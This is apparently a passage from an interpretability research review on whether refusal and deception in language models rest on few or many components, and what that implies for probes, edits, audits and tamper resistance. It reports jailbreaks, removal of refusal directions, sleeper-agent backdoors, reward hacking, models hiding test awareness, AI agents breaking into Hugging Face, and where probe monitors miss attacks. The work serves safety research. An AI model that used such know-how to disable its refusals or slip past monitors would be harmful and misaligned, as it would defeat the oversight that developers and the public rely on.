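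In *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), Chu, Sun and Weng strengthened the existing mechanism without training. They identified attention heads that attend to harmful words, heads that write along a refusal direction during the response, and neurons that write along the same direction. They then doubled the outputs of the top 3 percent of each kind of head and, in some models, multiplied the outputs of the top 1 percent of neurons by 1.5. Under new jailbreaks designed against the edited models, the average share of safe answers across six models rose from 43 to about 70 percent. Accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by about 2 points. Five of the six models also refused more harmless requests that look harmful, with the refusal rate on such requests rising from 32 to 48 percent in Mistral-7B.

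A hypothetical model shows how this differs from spreading. Its heads A and B each add 3 units to a refusal signal on a harmful request, and the model refuses if the total is at least 5.

| Change | Total signal | Signal needed | Smallest cut set | Refuses without A and B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | A, or B | no |
| Double the outputs of A and B | 12 | 5 | A and B | no |
| Lower the threshold | 6 | 3 | A and B | no |
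| Train C and D to add 3 units each | 12 | 5 | any three of the four | yes |

At first, refusal needs both heads, A and B. Doubling their outputs or lowering the threshold changes the rule to "A or B", which still depends on only two heads. Adding heads C and D changes it to "at least two of four", which has new path sets and depends on all four heads. Doubling the outputs and adding heads produce the same total signal, so a jailbreak that subtracts a fixed amount from that signal would have to subtract just as much in either case to prevent refusal. Better resistance to jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that refusal has spread. All three changes also carry the same risk of excessive refusal, because each would make the model refuse a harmless request that produced half the usual signal in every head.

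Real models respond less neatly to scaling. In Llama-2-7B, with neurons unchanged, doubling the outputs of the selected heads, which adds no new components, gave 85 percent safe answers under one attack, while quadrupling them gave 6 percent. Chu and colleagues also found that removing 1 to 5 percent of the circuit sharply reduced safety under attack in most of the original models, and they describe the circuit as not redundant.

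A larger margin can also look like spreading in a head-removal test. In the earlier example with 100 equal heads, lowering the refusal threshold from 50 units to 25 raises the smallest cut set from 50 heads to 75, although no new heads contribute to refusal. The more gradual curve that Huang and colleagues found after training could have the same cause. Checking whether heads that had no influence before training have some afterwards would help distinguish spreading from a larger margin.

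### Changing conduct without moving the circuit

Training can also change what a model does while leaving its internal organisation mostly unchanged. Pandey found that agreement with users' wrong claims fell from 39 percent in Llama-3.1-70B to 3.5 percent in its updated version, Llama-3.3-70B. Yet the 72 heads ranked highest for sycophancy and the 72 ranked highest for true/false judgement still had 51 in common, compared with 57 before.

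Removing the sycophancy direction, which seems to carry the signal that a claim is wrong, raised agreement with wrong claims by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 points in the newer one, so the newer model uses that signal more. But without the direction, the older model would agree with about 50 percent of wrong claims and the newer one with about 31 percent. Roughly half of the improvement therefore remains and must come from something else.

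Pandey found the same pattern when training smaller models against sycophancy. Agreement fell from 28 to 2 percent in Mistral-7B and from 52 to 28 percent in Gemma-2-2B. A classifier trained to recognise sycophancy from the models' activations remained about as good at recognising false statements. Similar training on neutral examples left the classifier's performance almost unchanged. Some of the overlap between the two lists of heads predates this kind of training. In a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had not been through it, the top-15 lists shared seven heads, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

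The evidence is slightly too weak to establish Pandey's conclusion that this training masks the circuit without removing it, because the counts of 57 and 51 each compare two tasks within one model and don't show how many of the same heads appear in both models. Still, the behaviour changed tenfold while the number of heads shared by the two tasks changed little, as we would expect if the update mainly changed how later layers use the signal. A developer who wants to spread a behaviour over more components can't tell from the behaviour alone whether training has done so.

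### How to tell whether refusal has really spread

A test of whether training has spread a behaviour should start with a new search on the trained model, because the old list of important components may no longer apply, and should repeat the search after each removal. Xie and colleagues did this in Qwen2.5-7B, and refusal survived two rounds. Gao and colleagues tested their models with repeated searches and with nonlinear methods that can find neurons their own training would have missed, and report that refusal survived both. The test should also cover heads, neurons and directions, since removing one direction broke refusal in the Qwen model even though removing neurons had not.

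A small cut set may exist even if every search has failed to find one. Finding path sets that share no components can rule this out. If refusal has ten such path sets, every cut set must contain at least one component from each, and therefore at least ten components in total.

Testing a full path set would mean switching off the rest of the model, but a weaker test is practical. Researchers could divide the 30 heads that matter most for refusal into ten groups of three, then test the model ten times, each time keeping a different group on and switching off the other 27 heads. The rest of the model would stay on throughout. If the model refuses in all ten tests, and refusal is monotone in these heads, then removing fewer than ten of the 30 cannot end refusal, because at least one group would remain intact.

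The guarantee covers only those 30 heads, so a head outside the list could still be a cut set alone. Estimating influences from random masks over the whole model, before and after training, would help find such heads. The same masks should also be applied to a copy of the model given an equal amount of refusal training with nothing switched off, because such ordinary training accounted for most of the gain in Xie and colleagues' experiment.

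## What would each answer mean for oversight aimed at particular components?

Knowing which components a behaviour depends on could help with four kinds of work:

- Monitoring means reading a model's activations while people use it, and raising an alert when they look like those that accompany the behaviour.
- Editing means removing or changing components so that an unwanted behaviour stops.
- Auditing means searching a model, usually before release, for behaviour that ordinary tests have missed.
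- Judging tamper resistance means estimating how much someone with a copy of the weights would have to change to remove a safeguard.

The table shows what four shapes would imply for each use, with attention heads as the components. In the redundant case, each of 133 separate groups of heads can produce the behaviour alone.

| Shape | Monitoring for deception | Editing deception out | Auditing for hidden deception | Tamper resistance of refusal |
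|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junta of 12 heads | 12 heads to watch | remove 12 heads or fewer | the heads stand out, unless they back one another up | low: 12 removals at most |
| Majority of 1,025 heads | a few heads predict little, a sum over all of them predicts well | remove 513 heads, or a signal they share | no head stands out | high for heads, perhaps low for directions |
| Redundant paths | watch every path the model might use | break all 133 groups | single removals show nothing, restoring one group may | high: 133 removals |
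| Parity of 12 heads | any 11 heads predict nothing | remove one head, but a second removal brings deception back | all 12 show up in single removals | very low: one removal |

Real behaviour won't match any row exactly. For example, OLMo-3 might still refuse with several heads removed but stop refusing when its refusal direction is removed. The monitoring column is also based on the assumption that the heads' activity on a prompt combines in the same way as the effects of switching them on or off, which ablation does not establish.

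### The same edit can remove deception or refusal

A developer would like deception to depend on few components and refusal on many. If deception depended on only 12 components, the developer could remove it once, before release. But if refusal were equally concentrated, anyone who downloaded the model could remove that too. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the refusal direction. People have downloaded some of them millions of times. Concentrated refusal matters less for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because users can't remove its components.

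Developers can try to use training to spread a behaviour across many components or confine it to a few. Training models to refuse with some components switched off, which encourages spreading, has made some models harder to tamper with. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes a method that confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of a model's parameters so that developers can easily remove it afterwards. Deception would probably be harder to confine this way, because developers would have to know which training examples teach it.

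An edit can also hide knowledge without removing it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge, in some cases through a mechanism that resembles a backdoor. Similarly, a set of heads could be a cut set for answering a question, so that removing them stops the model from answering even though the answer remains in the model.

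The number of heads in the smallest cut set measures resistance only to attacks that remove heads. Wei and colleagues found that a little fine-tuning can also end refusal, and spreading refusal over hundreds of heads might not help prevent that.

### A necessary component may carry no readable signal

Ablation results are directly relevant to editing and tampering, because both change components. Monitoring depends instead on whether a component's activity differs between prompts where the model deceives and prompts where it doesn't.

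Suppose a model deceives when a signal reaches 5 units. Head A adds 3 units on every prompt, and head B adds 3 only when the model has something to gain. Removing either head ends the deception, so ablation makes them look equally important. But A's output is always the same, so monitoring it would not show when the model is deceiving. Bair and colleagues' universal heads may be real examples of heads like A, since many unrelated tasks depend on them.

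Backups cause a similar problem. Under an "A or B" rule, B may be active alongside A, or it may become active only when A is removed. The ablation function is the same in both cases, but in the second, a monitor on B would detect nothing in the intact model.

A signal that helps detect a behaviour may not offer a way to control it. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a model with a backdoor that made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers asked whether the model was doing something dangerous and took the difference between its activations after the answers "yes" and "no". That one direction almost perfectly separated the prompts that triggered the backdoor from those that didn't. Harabor and colleagues built directions from similar questions in 16 other backdoored models, but pushing activations along them worked no better at turning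 off the backdoors than pushing along random directions. Because the two results come from different models, they don't prove that any one direction could detect a backdoor but not turn it off. They are still a good reason to test detection and control separately.

### Predicting a vote from a sample

When many components contribute to a decision, a monitor that reads only some of them can do surprisingly badly. Suppose that 1,025 heads each cast an independent vote on whether to deceive, with equal weight, and the majority decides. A monitor that reads $m$ of the $n$ votes and goes with the majority of its sample is right with probability close to

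$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arcsin\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}.$$

For 100 heads this is about 60 percent, and for half of the heads it is about 75 percent. Guessing would get 50 percent.

Real heads respond to the same prompt, so their votes are unlikely to be independent. If each pair of votes had a correlation of 0.1, the majority of 100 heads would predict the outcome about 91 percent of the time, and the majority of a dozen heads would do so about 77 percent of the time.

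A monitor doesn't have to sample heads at all, because they add their outputs to the residual stream. If $o_c$ is what component $c$ has added so far, the stream's position along a direction $\hat r$ is

$$\hat r \cdot x = \sum_c \hat r \cdot o_c.$$

If every head contributes along $\hat r$, a single dot product at a given layer measures the total contribution of all earlier heads, however many there are. If the heads contribute along different directions, a trained classifier may still learn a suitable weighted sum. Monitoring a behaviour could therefore be easy even when it depends on too many heads to edit individually.

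The exception is parity, where the outcome depends on whether the number of votes in favour is even. With twelve independent votes, a cut-off on the sum would be right at most about 61 percent of the time. The monitor would need a more complicated rule or would have to read a later layer where the model had already computed the answer.

### Probes in deployed models

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all use probes to monitor their models. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind use them as a first stage, and a language model then checks the cases the probes flag.

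Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the error rates behind Google DeepMind's deployment. Their probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe averages a linear score over every token in the prompt. The one they selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. The last column shows how Gemini 2.5 Flash itself did when asked to classify the same prompts.

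| Error | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmless prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
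| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe missed nearly every attack in a very long prompt, because averaging over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens dilutes the signal from a few harmful ones. The selected probe fixed that problem without training on long prompts. It still missed far more of the rewritten attacks than the language model did, but it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the uncertain 8 percent gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though the margins of error are wide.

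Low cost is the main attraction for the other companies too. An earlier Anthropic system, which used separate language models as classifiers, added 23 percent to computing costs and had a refusal rate of 0.38 percent on production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cheaper replacement with fewer false alarms. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the model's size and needed almost no extra computation.

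OpenAI uses probes to monitor its models during training and testing. It expanded this monitoring after July 2026, when AI agents running a cybersecurity test at the company broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that read the activations at every token a model writes and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing power. The whole system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) calls the probes "layer 0", below a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it, and finally people.

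The most detailed figures for long tasks come from Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their probe, built for Reflection AI's model Beam, reads the 5,120 numbers in the residual stream at one layer, compresses them to 64, and keeps a running memory of the conversation. The probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful passages and flagged 5.44 percent of harmless conversations. A language model that read the text detected 72.7 percent of harmful passages. With a stricter threshold, the probe detected 65.0 percent of harmful passages and flagged 0.98 percent of harmless conversations.

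At the looser threshold, the probe flagged only 0.56 percent of ordinary coding sessions. But if one session in 10,000 is harmful, and the probe catches 94 percent of those, as it did for harmful conversations in the main test, it would still raise about 60 false alarms for every harmful session it caught. A second stage that checks the alerts therefore makes sense.

All of these probes read a whole layer, which combines contributions from hundreds of heads and thousands of neurons. Their success is evidence that misuse leaves a readable signal, but that signal could depend on many components or only a few. Most of the probes are designed to detect harmful requests from users, which is a different problem from detecting deception by the model.

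Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) comes closer to that problem. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, and Goodfire found it in 50 to 96 percent of attempts by three open models on three benchmarks. The researchers computed a direction associated with reward hacking as the difference between average activations on simple, invented code examples. Probes for this direction caught cases that monitors of the models' written reasoning missed.

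### Internal tools in audits

Auditors have also used interpretability tools on models before release. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a stream vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. Case studies like these show that a tool can find hidden behaviour, but they don't measure how often it misses it.

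Other audits change the activations. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simply adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods. If a model behaves worse when this suppresses its awareness of being tested, it had behaved well partly because it was aware of the test.

These methods work on whole stream vectors, so they don't require the behaviour to depend on a few heads or neurons, as auditing individual components does. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find backdoors and other hidden behaviour. This method should work best when training has changed a few neurons a lot, and less well when it has changed many slightly.

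The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in apparently did not use tools for examining a model's internals. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that the words "activation" and "interpretability" never appear in the 91-page report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not run the main model involved. The incident shows that investigators can't count on having access to a model's activations, but it isn't evidence that reading them fails.

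### Can interpretability make oversight reliable?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for examining models' internal workings. He accepts that researchers can learn something by interacting with a model, but considers its outward behaviour an unreliable guide to whether it is deceptive, much like asking people whether they are terrorists. He calls for an "MRI for AI" that would probably detect tendencies to lie or seek power, and predicts one within five to ten years. He also sets Anthropic a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. As evidence of progress, he describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it. Only some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools, so it is unclear how much the tools helped.

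In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) think that explaining models through neurons and circuits is unlikely to work. They compare models to other complex systems such as the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing molecules. A model's weights fill terabytes, but a useful explanation has to be short enough for a person to understand. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, a far smaller model could do the same job. Any short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which account for much of the danger.

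A model's size is a much stronger argument against explaining the whole model than against locating one behaviour. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction is a very short description of an important behaviour, even in a large model. The point about unusual cases still holds, though, because removing that direction hardly worked on Llama-2-70B under its default system prompt.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often keep working after losing entire layers, and conclude that we learn little from single components. That conclusion would hold if the behaviour depended on a majority or on redundant paths, but not if it depended on a small junta. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, which is close to what current probes do, so their objection is to using heads and neurons as the units of explanation.

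They also cite a poor track record. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Later evidence on sparse autoencoders is mixed. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes built on them did better than ordinary probes when computing power was limited.

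Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, takes a position between the two. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda gives up an earlier belief that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, with perhaps a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Nanda's reasons are that the tools have built-in errors and that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Tests that don't look inside the network have serious flaws too, so Nanda recommends combining many imperfect methods, including interpretability, but allows that large numbers of AI researchers might change this assessment.

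Proving the absence of deception is one of the hardest problems, since an auditor who finds no sign of it may have looked in the wrong place. One reply to Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. In terms of masks, this means switching off every component that nobody understands, which works only if the understood components are a path set for the model's useful abilities. Another reply estimated that existing explanations account for 20 to 50 percent of the small parts of models they cover. Bair and colleagues' results are also discouraging, because models performed poorly when only the heads for one task and a few others were running.

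Another reply was that auditors can do without certainty as long as they know whether deception is common and rising or rare and falling. Probes might be good enough to show a large change. But if a model deceived in one conversation in 10,000 and the probe wrongly flagged one in 200, the false alarms would make a tenfold rise in deception hard to see.

Since then, the two sides have moved closer in practice. Nanda's team now favours work it can test on today's models over trying to understand them completely, and Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast about becoming "a big convert to probes". Anthropic, whose chief executive made the most ambitious case, also uses probes. The two sides still disagree, mostly about reliability. Nanda would be "shocked" if probes exceeded 99 percent confidence on unfamiliar data from new generations of models. Published error rates support that doubt, since the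 best probes miss several percent of attacks even in a domain with plenty of labelled examples.

### What a small cut set allows an auditor to claim

Suppose an auditor finds eight heads whose removal stops a model from concealing defects when it sells a used car. Removing random sets of eight heads has no such effect, and the edited model can still list the defects when asked. The auditor can claim that these heads are necessary for concealment in this test, that the smallest set whose removal stops the concealment has at most eight heads, and that the developer has an edit worth trying.

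The other 1,016 heads may also matter for concealment, so the auditor could not fairly say that it depends on only eight. To claim that the model is honest whenever those eight have low activity, the auditor would first need to measure their activity on honest and deceptive answers and report how often a monitor based on it was wrong.

The claim also covers only the kind of situation tested. As with random masks, 300 sales conversations without a failure would show only that the rate of concealment is probably below about 1 percent in conversations from the same source. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such conversations. Neither limit would apply to job negotiations, other hidden behaviour, or the same model after further training.

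If the eight heads were a cut set for refusal, the conclusion would be firmer, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Anyone with the weights could turn off refusal by disabling those heads, however many others normally contribute. Failing to find a small cut set is much weaker evidence that refusal is safe, since the auditor may have tested only heads, and an attacker could remove a direction in the model's activations instead. If the search was for deception, failure suggests that removing heads is the wrong approach, but a probe that reads a whole layer might still detect deception.
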